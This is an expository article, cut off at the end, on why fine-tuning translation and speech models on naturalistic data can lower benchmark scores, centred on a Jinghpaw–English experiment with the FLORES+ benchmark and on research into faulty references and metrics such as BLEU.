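# When training on real-world data lowers a model's benchmark score

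## Benchmarks, fine-tuning and two scores that disagree

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen body of data. Developers usually fine-tune a general model to fit it to a particular use, and they expect its scores to rise. Sometimes, however, a model fine-tuned on a small amount of authentic material does better on a realistic test set (items drawn from the intended use, or made to resemble it) but worse on the standard benchmark. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for translation to and from Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. The lower score has several possible explanations, and they lead to opposite decisions about which version of the model to use.

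### What a benchmark stands for

A benchmark pairs a task with a metric to stand for an ability that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the stored one. The ability one wants is the target, and the score one measures in its place is a proxy.

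Fields put up with proxies because researchers need a shared test to compare their systems. If two groups each test a translation system on sentences of their own choosing, neither learns whose system is better. Languages with little digital text were long in roughly that position, because the few test sets that covered many of them came from narrow domains, such as religious texts or COVID-19 material, or from error-prone automatic matching. To fix this, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) built the test set described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. They took 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, a children's non-fiction site and a travel guide, and had professional translators translate them into 101 languages. A second company checked the work and sent poor translations back. Since every language has the same sentences, anyone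 can test any of 10,100 translation directions and compare the result with everyone else's.

How good a proxy is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of ability on problems with large numbers. With a team of 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of validity. An artificial task can still predict real performance well, but readers have to assume so for nearly half of these benchmarks.

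### What fine-tuning changes, and on what data

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into probabilities for each possible next piece of output. In fine-tuning, a program feeds in an example, compares the model's probabilities with the desired output, and shifts the weights slightly to make that output more probable. It repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning a model to translate folk tales may also change how it translates news reports, because the weights that the program shifts help with both. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities from training on new data catastrophic forgetting.

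Engineers can limit how many weights they train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small set of added ones. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) tried both methods on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The best fully fine-tuned model and the best LoRA model scored within half a percentage point of each other on the benchmark.

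A model learns the style of its training texts along with the skill they teach. Akeret's training texts were mostly television subtitles, whose editors shorten sentences and change tenses to fit the screen. A model that learns to understand dialect from these subtitles also learns to shorten sentences and change tenses in its own writing.

Naturalistic data are text, speech or other records that people produced for their own purposes rather than for a dataset. The non-English sentences in FLORES-101, by contrast, are translations made solely for the benchmark. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "translationese", the stiff, over-literal style of translated text. They expected its effect to be marginal because systems for these languages still made much worse mistakes, but that reasoning becomes weaker as the systems improve.

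Speech benchmarks have a similar problem. According to Akeret, speakers for the main Swiss German test sets read a Standard German sentence and then said it in dialect. Their recordings combine dialect sounds with Standard German word order, whereas people talking on a broadcast form their sentences as they normally would.

Taguchi and colleagues classify both recorded Jinghpaw narratives and example sentences from a usage dictionary as naturalistic, though the dictionary sentences fit the definition less well.

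### How a correct answer loses points

BLEU, for many years the dominant score in machine translation, runs from 0 to 100. It depends on the word sequences that an output shares with the reference, which is the answer stored in the test set. A program lists every single word, pair, triple and run of four words in the output, and works out what fraction of each kind also occurs in the reference. Call these fractions p1 to p4. Then:

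BLEU = 100 × BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which keeps a system from scoring well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the output is shorter, where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

The reference in this example is a sentence from the English translation of the Jinghpaw narratives, without its capital and full stop: "it was really difficult for them to cross the river". The three outputs below are invented.

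| Output | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it was very hard for them to cross the river | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 3/7 | 1 | 58 |
| they had great trouble getting across the river | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.78 | 9 |
| it was really difficult for them to cross the road | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 1 | 88 |

A single zero would make the whole product zero, so the standard software replaces zeros with small values, here 1/12 and 1/20. The third output gets by far the best score, even though it is wrong and the first two are right.

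A single sentence exaggerates the problem because BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set. If two systems differ from the references randomly, much of the effect on their scores evens out, but this doesn't happen when only one system shares the references' habits of wording.

More references would help, but most test sets have only one. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same English–Finnish translations at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Switching between common settings for splitting text into words also changed scores by as much as 1.8 points.

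A newer score, chrF++, compares sequences of up to six characters as well as single words and word pairs, so that "crossing" earns some credit against "cross". It combines precision P (the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output), and gives recall double weight:

chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

In *CHRF++*, Popović (2017) compared several such scores with human ratings of translations into English and Russian. Scores based on words alone were often too low for translations that people rated highly. The average correlation with the ratings was 0.585 for chrF++, compared with 0.526 for a score based on runs of up to four words. So chrF++ reduces the problem, but "very hard" still scores low against "really difficult", because the two phrases share no sequence of two or more letters.

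Word error rate (WER) measures errors in speech recognition, so lower is better. A program finds the smallest number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the reference transcript into the model's output, then divides it by the number of words in the reference. In one of Akeret's examples, the output was "im Norden von Frankreich" and the reference was "im Norden Frankreichs". Both mean "in the north of France", but the program counts "von" as an insertion and "Frankreich" as a substitution. With two errors and a three-word reference, the WER is 67%.

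Such cases can account for much of a model's WER. Akeret had a classifier sort 5,750 transcripts from a model with a WER of 25.6%, and transcripts with genuine errors accounted for only 13.8 points of it. Nearly all the rest came from correct content in different words. The exact split is uncertain because only 60 transcripts were checked by hand, though the check suggested that the classifier had been too strict with the model. Swiss German is also an unusually bad case for WER because the speech is in dialect and the reference is in Standard German, so the task is partly translation.

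Training and test data can differ in more than wording. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference in kind between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Akeret's training clips typically began with 0.04 seconds of silence and the test clips with almost two seconds, and some early fine-tuned models filled the gap with stock phrases that nobody had spoken. Trimming the silence cut one model's WER from 30.5% to 27.3% without changing the model or its ability to transcribe dialect.

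### Four possible outcomes

Fine-tuning a model can raise or lower its benchmark score and, separately, its score on a realistic test set, so there are four possible results if both scores change.

| | Benchmark score rises | Benchmark score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic score rises | The training helped on both | The disputed case |
| Realistic score falls | Benchmark optimisation | The training did damage |

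Benchmark optimisation means score gains that come from features peculiar to a benchmark and do not carry over to other data. Akeret showed how large these gains can be by training Whisper on the test set itself, with no other Swiss German data. On a sample of 200 items, the WER fell from 25.7% to 13.9%, which was better than several published systems. Akeret attributes the gain to convention matching, where a model scores better by reproducing the test set's usual wording or spelling without improving at the skill tested. Memorised answers must also account for some of the gain, since the model had trained on them.

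The discussion below is about the top right cell. This case is partly the reverse of benchmark optimisation. If a model can gain points by learning a benchmark's conventions, it can also lose points when further training makes it stop following them.

### What a benchmark score is made of

To see how that could happen, it helps to sort the items a model gets right by the reason it gets them right.

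A model scores on some items through skill, and any fair marker would accept its answers. It scores on others only because it phrases or spells the answer the way the reference does, and an equally able model that follows different conventions would lose the point. The remaining items have wrong references, and the model scores by making the same mistake. One Japanese reference in the current version of FLORES is wrong in this way. The English sentence reports a politician's charge that the photogenic Ma "was more style than substance". In the Japanese reference, the politician says instead that Ma looks better in photographs than in person, so a good translation would lose points.

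A model may make the same mistake as a human translator because the translator copied from a machine. Goyal and colleagues found that the most significant problem in their automatic checks was translators pasting in the output of online translation engines. They built a filter to reject such copies. Any that get past a filter like that contain the engine's mistakes, which a model with similar training data could well repeat.

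Suppose a model gets 60 of a benchmark's 100 items right before fine-tuning and 53 right afterward.

| Items won by | Before | After, version A | After, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 40 | 46 | 33 |
| Matching conventions | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Matching wrong references | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 53 | 53 |

The published score is 53 in both versions. In version A, the model has become more skilful and wins six more items by skill, but it has also picked up the wording of its new training data and loses thirteen items it used to win by resemblance. In version B, the model has kept its old wording habits but become less skilful.

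A better result on a realistic test does not settle which version applies. A translation model could improve at everyday conversation and get worse at news reports, and its realistic score would then rise under version B as well. With BLEU or chrF++, the sorting is also less clean than in the table, since one sentence can earn part of its credit for each reason. To tell the versions apart, someone who knows the language has to read the outputs.

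There are four plausible explanations for the drop. The benchmark may be faulty, so the lost points were never evidence of ability. The model may have lost a real ability that the realistic test set doesn't cover. The training may have been careless, and a better mix of data or gentler changes to the weights would have raised the realistic score without lowering the benchmark score. Or the problem may lie with measurement in general, since Goodhart's law suggests that any score, including the realistic one, will stop tracking its target once people optimise for it.

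## The Jinghpaw translation experiment

About a million people speak Jinghpaw, a Tibeto-Burman language used as a common language among the peoples of Myanmar's Kachin State. Very little Jinghpaw text has a reliable translation, so anyone building a translator has to start with a general multilingual model and train it on whatever parallel text they can find. Taguchi and colleagues did this with folk tales from fieldwork and some other material.

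### The benchmark and the starting models

The benchmark is FLORES+, the current version of FLORES-101. In 2022, researchers at Meta added Jinghpaw and other languages, roughly doubling the total, and called the result FLORES-200. The Open Language Data Initiative, a volunteer group, now maintains the set and accepts corrections. The English sentences average 21 words. About half cover travel, and most of the rest cover politics, science and crime. A language entered FLORES-200 only once independent raters agreed with at least 90% of its translations, according to *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024).

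Taguchi and colleagues started from two models, NLLB-600M and NLLB-1.3B, which have about 600 million and 1.3 billion weights and came from the same Meta project, No Language Left Behind (NLLB). The NLLB team filtered benchmark sentences out of its training data but compared training methods by their scores on the development portion of FLORES-200. The benchmark therefore had some influence on these models, so a fall in their scores on it is a little less surprising than it would be for models developed without it.

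### The training and test texts

The main training text was 38,113 sentence pairs from recorded narratives, mostly folk tales. The linguist Keita Kurabe, a member of the team, collected the narratives in Kachin State, and native speakers of Jinghpaw translated them into English. Another 3,151 pairs came from example sentences in Kurabe's dictionary of Jinghpaw usage.

The third source was a set of about a million Jinghpaw–English pairs that Meta had matched automatically from the web. Some were misaligned or in the wrong language. The team removed duplicates and pairs of very unequal length, which left 121,081. These make up three quarters of the combined training set, and most seem to come from the Bible.

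There were three test sets:

- 743 narrative sentences held back from the training corpus
- 222 dialogue sentences from Kurabe's *Jinghpaw Reader*
- 1,011 FLORES+ sentences

The team trained each translation direction separately, for up to 20 passes through the data, and kept the version with the highest BLEU on a validation set of 755 narrative and 997 FLORES+ sentences. Selecting on this mixed set should have favoured versions that still did well on the benchmark, so a selection rule that ignored the benchmark can't explain the drop.

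### The scores

These are the BLEU scores for NLLB-600M. The first three score columns are for translation into English and the last three for translation into Jinghpaw.

| Training data | Narratives → Eng. | Dialogues → Eng. | FLORES+ → Eng. | Narratives → Jin. | Dialogues → Jin. | FLORES+ → Jin. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.32 | 17.35 | 12.77 | 3.67 | 13.05 | 9.68 |
| Dictionary | 4.58 | 18.08 | 9.73 | 4.61 | 17.10 | 8.06 |
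| Narratives | 12.58 | 22.41 | 5.91 | 10.99 | 18.90 | 1.65 |
| Narratives + dictionary | 12.55 | 22.30 | 6.04 | 11.40 | 21.75 | 2.50 |
| All three | 12.86 | 23.35 | 6.88 | 11.43 | 21.17 | 3.94 |

The larger model, NLLB-1.3B, gave much the same picture:

| Training data | Narratives → Eng. | Dialogues → Eng. | FLORES+ → Eng. | Narratives → Jin. | Dialogues → Jin. | FLORES+ → Jin. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
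| None (baseline) | 2.29 | 16.66 | 13.95 | 4.15 | 16.95 | 10.97 |
| Dictionary | 4.23 | 24.57 | 10.90 | 4.48 | 20.17 | 6.12 |
| Narratives | 12.95 | 18.09 | 5.48 | 12.19 | 24.41 | 2.26 |
| Narratives + dictionary | 12.95 | 23.49 | 5.41 | 12.30 | 22.75 | 3.74 |
| All three | 13.40 | 22.44 | 4.87 | 12.78 | 23.01 | 3.60 |

The experiment included sixteen fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two model sizes, two translation directions and four sets of training data. All sixteen scored above their baseline on narratives and dialogues but below it on FLORES+. The character-based score, chrF++, moved in the same direction as BLEU in every case, so BLEU's use of whole-word matching did not create the pattern.

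In the dictionary-only runs, training on only about three thousand example sentences lowered each model's FLORES+ score for translation into English by three points. The drop therefore doesn't depend on the folk tales, although adding them roughly doubles it.

The dialogue gains are the best evidence that the models improved in some general way, since none of the training text came from the dialogue source. But the gains are erratic. Training on the dictionary alone raised the larger model's dialogue score by almost eight points for translation into English, and the smaller model's by less than one. With only 222 test sentences, gaps of a few points between fine-tuned models probably mean little. It is more persuasive that all sixteen fine-tuned models improved, though they were tested on the same sentences, so their results are not independent.

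Adding the web pairs barely improved the benchmark score. The smaller model recovered about a point in each translation direction, and the larger model recovered nothing. This is unsurprising if the pairs are mostly Bible verses, which contain no more about politics or motorsport than the folk tales do.

### What the translations look like

An overlapping team had already published the scores in March 2025, five months before the English paper, in a Japanese conference paper on machine translation from fieldwork data, *フィールドワークデータによるジンポー語機械翻訳* (田口, 倉部 and colleagues, 2025). The Japanese paper also includes a few outputs from the larger model after training on narratives and dictionary sentences.

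In one example, from a story, the reference is "One day, he could hunt a boar", and the model wrote "He got a wild boar." Apart from the missing "one day", this is a fair translation and arguably better English than the reference. But it shares only three words with the reference, and some of the low narrative scores must come from cases like this.

The benchmark example is different because even a better reference would not have made the model's translation acceptable. The English original identifies a pilot as Squadron Leader Dilokrit Pattavee. The model translated the Jinghpaw as "The captain was also known as a bat," which omits the name and makes no sense.

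In the other direction, into Jinghpaw, the model kept a garbled form of the pilot's name and ended the sentence with "da", a particle meaning roughly "it is said" that Jinghpaw storytellers use to mark hearsay. 田口 and colleagues noticed it in translations of many kinds of text unrelated to folk tales. In a news report it is a mistake, because it presents a fact as a rumour. In the narrative test, it will often match the reference and raise the score. Part of the narrative gain into Jinghpaw therefore probably comes from matching conventions, which is what critics of benchmarks complain about, though nobody has measured how much.

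田口 and colleagues interpreted the benchmark drop as forgetting, with training on stories making the models weaker at specialised subjects. They called for more varied and better balanced training data. The English paper also notes the mismatch of subject matter, but focuses on what a good benchmark score means when the reference translations are themselves doubtful. The scores are the same in both papers, but the English paper adds a systematic check of the references and a test of how much copied names can raise a score.

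### How faulty the Jinghpaw text is

Taguchi and colleagues recruited one native speaker each of Jinghpaw, Asante Twi, Japanese and South Azerbaijani. Each speaker compared the first 50 sentences of the FLORES+ development portion in their language with the English, labelled any errors, and rated them minor, major or critical. A critical error makes a translation unfit for use.

Goyal and colleagues set the 90% standard for FLORES-101 but did not publish the exact formula behind it, so Taguchi and colleagues devised two. The first gives each sentence 3 points if it is correct, 2 if it has minor errors, 1 if it has major errors and 0 if it has critical errors, then expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum. The second subtracts 1, 5 or 10 points per error, depending on severity, and divides the total by the number of words, which makes it more lenient on long sentences.

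| Language | Correct, of 50 | With critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40.0% | 70.9% |

Asante Twi meets the standard under some formulas but not others, while Jinghpaw fails under all of them. One of the critical errors in Jinghpaw is in a sentence about police who asked protesters to move back on to the pavement, because the police had to balance the right to protest against the traffic building up. The Jinghpaw translation mentions neither the police nor the protest. Translated back into English, it says that someone told people to move sideways and "to organize the houses that blocked the way".

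Although only one of the fifty sentences was correct, 36 of the other 49 had errors that the annotator rated below critical. A translation with a misspelling or a clumsy phrase can still serve as a rough reference. But correcting the Jinghpaw sentences took word changes amounting to 76% of their length, so a model that wrote exactly what the annotator wanted would have scored badly against the published text.

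The faults in the South Azerbaijani sentences are different. The annotator marked 29 of the 50 for spelling, often because they lacked an invisible character that keeps certain letters from joining. Modern written South Azerbaijani varies in its use of this character, so a second annotator might have marked fewer sentences. But BLEU counts a word with the wrong spacing as a different word.

Some sentences would have been hard for any translator. Jinghpaw has no accepted term for a tennis "net point", a "pit stop" or a football "goal", and no native word for spring, since Kachin State doesn't have four seasons. The translator who wrote the reference had to improvise these terms, and another translator who improvised differently would lose points.

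The check has limits, most of which Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge. With only one annotator per language, a low percentage correct could mean either that the annotator was strict or that the text was bad. The first 50 sentences also come from only about fourteen articles, because FLORES takes several consecutive sentences from each. The models were scored on the test portion, which nobody checked. That portion is probably not much better, since all the text in the language went through the same quality process, but the figure of 2% correct may not apply to it exactly.

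### What other corrections did to scores

Other language communities have found similar faults. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues) fixes errors in the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu texts. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) reports two further revisions. Linguists corrected 36% of the Standard Moroccan Tamazight sentences, and a Norwegian team changed two thirds of the sentences in Bokmål, the more widely used written form of Norwegian.

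The Tamazight and Norwegian revisions moved scores in opposite directions. In *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*, Oktem, Farhi and colleagues found that several translation systems, including NLLB, scored higher against the corrected Tamazight, so the old text had understated their ability. The corrected Norwegian was a harder test than the old one. The revisers had removed anglicisms and word-for-word renderings, which machine translation also tends to produce, so the old text had probably inflated the systems' scores.

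Either could be true of Jinghpaw, and no one can say which until someone corrects the text and scores the models again. Dale and colleagues list no Jinghpaw revision, but someone could submit one, since WMT, the annual machine translation conference, invited further contributions to FLORES+ for its 2026 round. No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the Jinghpaw experiment.

### The same text as question and as answer

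The faulty Jinghpaw text in FLORES+ is the reference when a model translates into Jinghpaw and the input when it translates into English. The reference for translation into English is the original sentence, because FLORES+ sentences were first written in English. After training on all the data, the smaller model's BLEU score fell by 46% into English and 59% into Jinghpaw, and the larger model's fell by 65% and 67%.

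Bad references explain this drop less well than they seem to. They lower every model's score, so they would cause a drop after fine-tuning only if the baseline had matched the mistakes and the fine-tuned model no longer did. That could happen in some languages if translators pasted in machine output. It is less likely in Jinghpaw, because Google Translate added the language only in 2024, two years after FLORES-200 came out. The references and the baseline could still share a tendency towards stiff, English-like phrasing, as the Norwegian case suggests.

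The references are sound for translation into English, so any problem with the benchmark must come from the Jinghpaw input. A faithful translation of the Jinghpaw sentence about the protest would describe houses blocking the way and score almost nothing. A model that knew how news reports usually go might use "11:20" and "move" to guess something closer to the original English. If the baseline was guessing like this, fine-tuning on folk tales could have made it more faithful and lowered its score. The benchmark would then be responsible for the drop, but through a different mechanism from the one that affects translation into Jinghpaw, and there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

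A change of subject matter could explain the falls in both directions with a single mechanism. A model trained on stories about hunters and river crossings may get worse at translating politics and motorsport, whichever language it is writing in. A change of style could also lower both scores, since the narratives teach the model how storytellers phrase things in Jinghpaw and how their translators phrase things in English. The similarity of the falls is therefore some evidence against bad references as the main cause, but it does little to show whether the model lost skill or changed its style.

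### Points for copying names

Taguchi and colleagues also suspected that models could raise their FLORES+ scores by copying names unchanged. To test this, they had GPT-4o pick out the names in each English sentence, then submitted those names alone as the translation into every language that uses the Latin alphabet. They added the word "dummy" fifty times to each output to avoid BLEU's penalty for short answers. These fake translations averaged 0.29 BLEU.

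The paper calls such scores non-trivial, but the untuned NLLB-600M scored 9.68 on the same scale when translating into Jinghpaw. Copying names is nearly useless as a way to cheat.

The padding makes the test too harsh, though. Three correct names among 50 dummy words are 6% of the output, but they would be 14% of a normal 21-word translation. A first name followed by a surname also earns credit as a matching pair. So names could easily matter more in real translations than 0.29 suggests. That may not be a fault, since getting names right is part of translating and people reading the news would miss them.

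Later work casts doubt on a related worry, that models do well on FLORES because they already know the particular names in it. Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, found that about 65% of the sentences in the development portion contain a name. They took 200 sentences with at least two names each and replaced the people, places and organisations with local ones, in 21 languages that did not include Jinghpaw. When 32 models translated both versions into English, their ranking hardly changed. Two models lost more than eight points on average, which suggests that they had adapted to FLORES itself, but NLLB-600M lost only 1.2. Its fall of almost six points in the Jinghpaw experiment would be hard to explain by familiar names alone. Because the new sentences have as many names as the old ones, the test does not show how much names in general contribute to a score.

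The example in which a pilot became a bat suggests that errors with names could explain part of the drop. If the fine-tuned models often omit or garble names, they would lose far more points on FLORES+ than on folk tales. Such errors would also be a real loss of ability. Neither paper counts the names preserved in each model's output, though this would be easy to do.

### What the design leaves open

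The narrative test sentences come from the same corpus as the narrative training sentences, with the same linguist behind them and presumably many of the same storytellers and translators. Taguchi and colleagues call their test material out-of-domain, meaning that it differs in kind from the training text, but that is true of the dialogues at most. They also don't say whether they held back whole stories or single sentences. If they held back single sentences, a model could have trained on the lines just before and after a test item. The rise from 2.32 to 12.86 shows that the model learned this corpus, but it is unknown how much of that learning would carry over to a story by someone else.

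The dialogues are a fairer test, but there are few of them and they may not be very realistic. One is "Is this a banana?", which sounds more like a language lesson than a natural conversation. They also come from the same linguist as the dictionary, so some of the dictionary's effect on the dialogue score may reflect that linguist's word choices appearing in both.

The team trained with one learning rate and never mixed in any news or encyclopaedic text. The experiment therefore shows that this training lowered the benchmark score, but not whether all training on folk tales must do so. The results also don't show which model a Jinghpaw speaker should use, because that depends on how much of what the speaker wants to translate resembles each test set.

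The most serious gap is that the paper reports no human ratings of the models' translations, although native speakers judged 200 of the benchmark's references. If the Jinghpaw annotator had rated translations of 50 FLORES+ sentences by the baseline and by a fine-tuned model, without knowing which was which, the ratings would have shown whether the model had really become worse at such sentences. The published outputs suggest that it had, but a handful of sentences from one training set-up can't settle the question.

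## The view that the benchmark is at fault

The Jinghpaw references are bad, but bad references explain a drop only if they lower the fine-tuned model's score more than the original model's. Anyone who blames a benchmark therefore has to argue that the original model got points it didn't deserve, and that training on authentic data removed them.

This could happen in three ways. The original model may have reproduced mistakes in the references. It may have been better suited to test sentences that nobody would naturally say or write. Or it may have followed the test makers' conventions, such as how they write numbers. Research on translation and on Swiss German speech recognition offers evidence for all three, but the quality of that evidence varies widely.

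### Wrong references

Classification benchmarks are the simplest case, because each reference is a single label, such as the name of the object in a photograph. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a search for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

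Suppose 33 of the 1,000 photographs in a test set are labelled wrongly. A model that has learned the same labelling mistakes from its training data might match 20 of the wrong labels, while a better model matches only 5. The first model is then wrongly credited with 15 more correct answers than the second. Even if the second model gets ten more of the other photographs right, its total is still five lower.

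The researchers looked for this effect in two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and did not find it. The ranking of models stayed the same after they removed or corrected the wrong labels. If a larger share of the photographs had been mislabelled, the small network ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A few per cent of wrong labels is therefore a weak explanation for a large drop in score. The Jinghpaw references are far outside that range, since the annotator accepted only one in fifty.

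Transcripts can be wrong in subtler ways. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) tested Whisper on speeches from the parliament of the canton of Bern, using the official minutes as references. In one clip the speaker says "und das isch schlächt" ("and that is bad"). Whisper correctly wrote "Und das ist schlecht", but the minutes leave out the "und", so the extra word counts as one error against a three-word reference, giving a WER of 33%. Other models had trained on these minutes and scored better than Whisper, possibly in part because they had learned to leave out the same words.

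### More natural translations with lower scores

The clearest cases of a better model scoring lower come from translation research in 2019 and 2020 on a technique called back-translation. A developer who wants an English-to-German system has plenty of German text but far fewer German sentences with English translations. So the developer has another system translate the German text into English, then trains the English-to-German system on the pairs. The English may be clumsy, but the German, which the model learns to produce, is naturalistic data.

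Test sets at the time mixed sentences first written in English with sentences first written in German. Researchers had noticed that back-translation raised an English–German system's BLEU score by several points on the sentences first written in German, but not on the others. Some suspected that back-translation only helped when the English input was itself a translation, which would make it useless to people translating text originally written in English.

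Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, asked professional translators to rate the output. The raters compared each translation with the source sentence, not with the reference, so they had no reason to favour the reference's wording. These are the results for natural input, with ratings in standard deviations above or below each rater's average:

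| Direction | BLEU without back-translation | BLEU with | Rating without | Rating with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German → English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| English → Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| Russian → English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The translators preferred the back-translation system in all four directions, although its BLEU score was lower in three.

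To test the suspicion about translated input, Edunov and colleagues had translators turn the German references back into English, producing a translated version of each English sentence. BLEU rose by six or seven points for both systems on this easier text, so the back-translation system had no special advantage there. The team then trained one language model on each system's German output and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On original German, perplexity was 82.2 for the model trained on the ordinary system's output and 57.4 for the one trained on the back-translation system's output, which indicates that back-translation had made the output more like real German. On translated German, the kind found in the references, the two were almost equal, at 37.2 and 36.8.

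If translated-sounding references are the problem, rewriting them should help. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, hired linguists to paraphrase German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then scored three English–German systems against both versions:

| System | Human rating | BLEU, ordinary references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
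|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With a second model that rewrites the output to sound natural | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The system that people liked least scored highest with the ordinary references. The paraphrased references ranked all three systems correctly, though with gaps of only 0.2 points. The team also looked at which sequences of four words or punctuation marks matched the references. For a leading 2019 system, the most common match with the ordinary references was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. The top matches with the paraphrased references were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

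Human raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the ordinary references (81.8 versus 85.3), so more accurate references don't always make a better test. Scoring against two ordinary references at once didn't improve BLEU's agreement with human raters, probably because the second translator had the same habits as the first.

In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag, Foster and colleagues developed two English–German systems from the same data. They used BLEU scores on ordinary references to make each design choice for the first system, and BLEU scores on paraphrased references for the second. Linguists then rated 1,000 translations from each system on a scale that ran up to 6. The second system averaged 4.72 and the first 4.27. In a separate comparison of fluency, raters preferred the second system 63.8% of the time and the first 27.2%.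 Yet the second system's ordinary BLEU score was 39.8, against 45.0 for the first, so a developer who relied on that score would have rejected the system that the linguists rated higher.

Part of the difference came from the standard technique of combining several models' predictions. Using four models raised ordinary BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered the paraphrased score from 13.6 to 13.3. The team suspected that combining models favours the common wording that they all agree on.

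These experiments show that a better translator can score five BLEU points lower, but they are less relevant to Jinghpaw. The English–German systems were already so good that much of the difference between them was in style, whereas the Jinghpaw model makes errors of meaning, such as translating "pilot" as "bat". BLEU also ranked systems fairly well when they differed widely in quality. Across all 22 English–German entries in WMT's 2019 competition, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the human one, which means that the two agreed on the order of about 86% of pairs of systems. Paraphrased references raised this only to about 90%.

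### Translated tests since then

Translated text can also distort a test when it is the input. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) reports that translated input inflates human ratings of translation systems and sometimes changes the systems' ranking. The effect was larger for language pairs with weaker systems, so it may be a particular problem for languages like Jinghpaw. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) found that the correlation between BLEU rankings on the two halves of mixed test sets was as low as 0.106.

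WMT dealt with the input problem in 2019 by using only sentences first written in the source language. But that makes every reference a translation, and back-translation looked useless when the references were translations. FLORES+ has the same problem for translation out of English.

Later work suggests that no choice of references will fix this completely. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), from researchers at Google, proves mathematically that accuracy and naturalness trade off against each other in translation, and shows this happening in systems from WMT's 2024 competition. According to the paper, developing a system to score well on BLEU makes its output more natural at first, but much less natural if taken too far. The researchers recommend plotting accuracy and naturalness separately instead of ranking systems by a single number. On that view, a drop in BLEU after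 training on natural text might reflect a shift from one good balance of accuracy and naturalness to another.

Large language models also translate too literally, which *Lost in Literalism* (2025) attributes to supervised training on translation examples. The team used scores that need no reference translation, such as how predictable the output is to a language model, because the references might also be too literal.

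However, a translated test can still be a good proxy for one written in the target language. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 29 models on machine translations of MMLU into five Nordic and Baltic languages with their scores on tests written in each language. MMLU is an English multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Agreement was closest for exams that covered much the same curriculum as MMLU, with a Kendall correlation as high as 0.89, which means the translated and native tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement was weakest for a test about Swedish people and events, with a correlation of 0.51, or about 76% of pairs in the same order.

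Strong models tend to do well on any test, so the team also checked whether the translated score added information after accounting for a model's size and general command of the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons, but not for the Swedish facts. The Swedish test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so its format may be partly responsible. Even so, the pattern suggests that translation does the most harm when it leaves a test with the wrong subject matter. FLORES+ can be criticized for its subject matter, which includes pit stops and tennis net points, but having translated Jinghpaw text does not by itself discredit it.

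### Dialect read from a page

Akeret applies the case against benchmarks to speech. The study uses the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set, which Plüss, Neukom and Vogel (2021) introduced in *SwissText 2021 Task 3*. The set contains 13 hours of speech from 178 people. Its sentences come from Common Voice, a public project that collects recordings of people reading aloud. According to Akeret, the speakers put these written sentences into dialect, and the written versions became the references.

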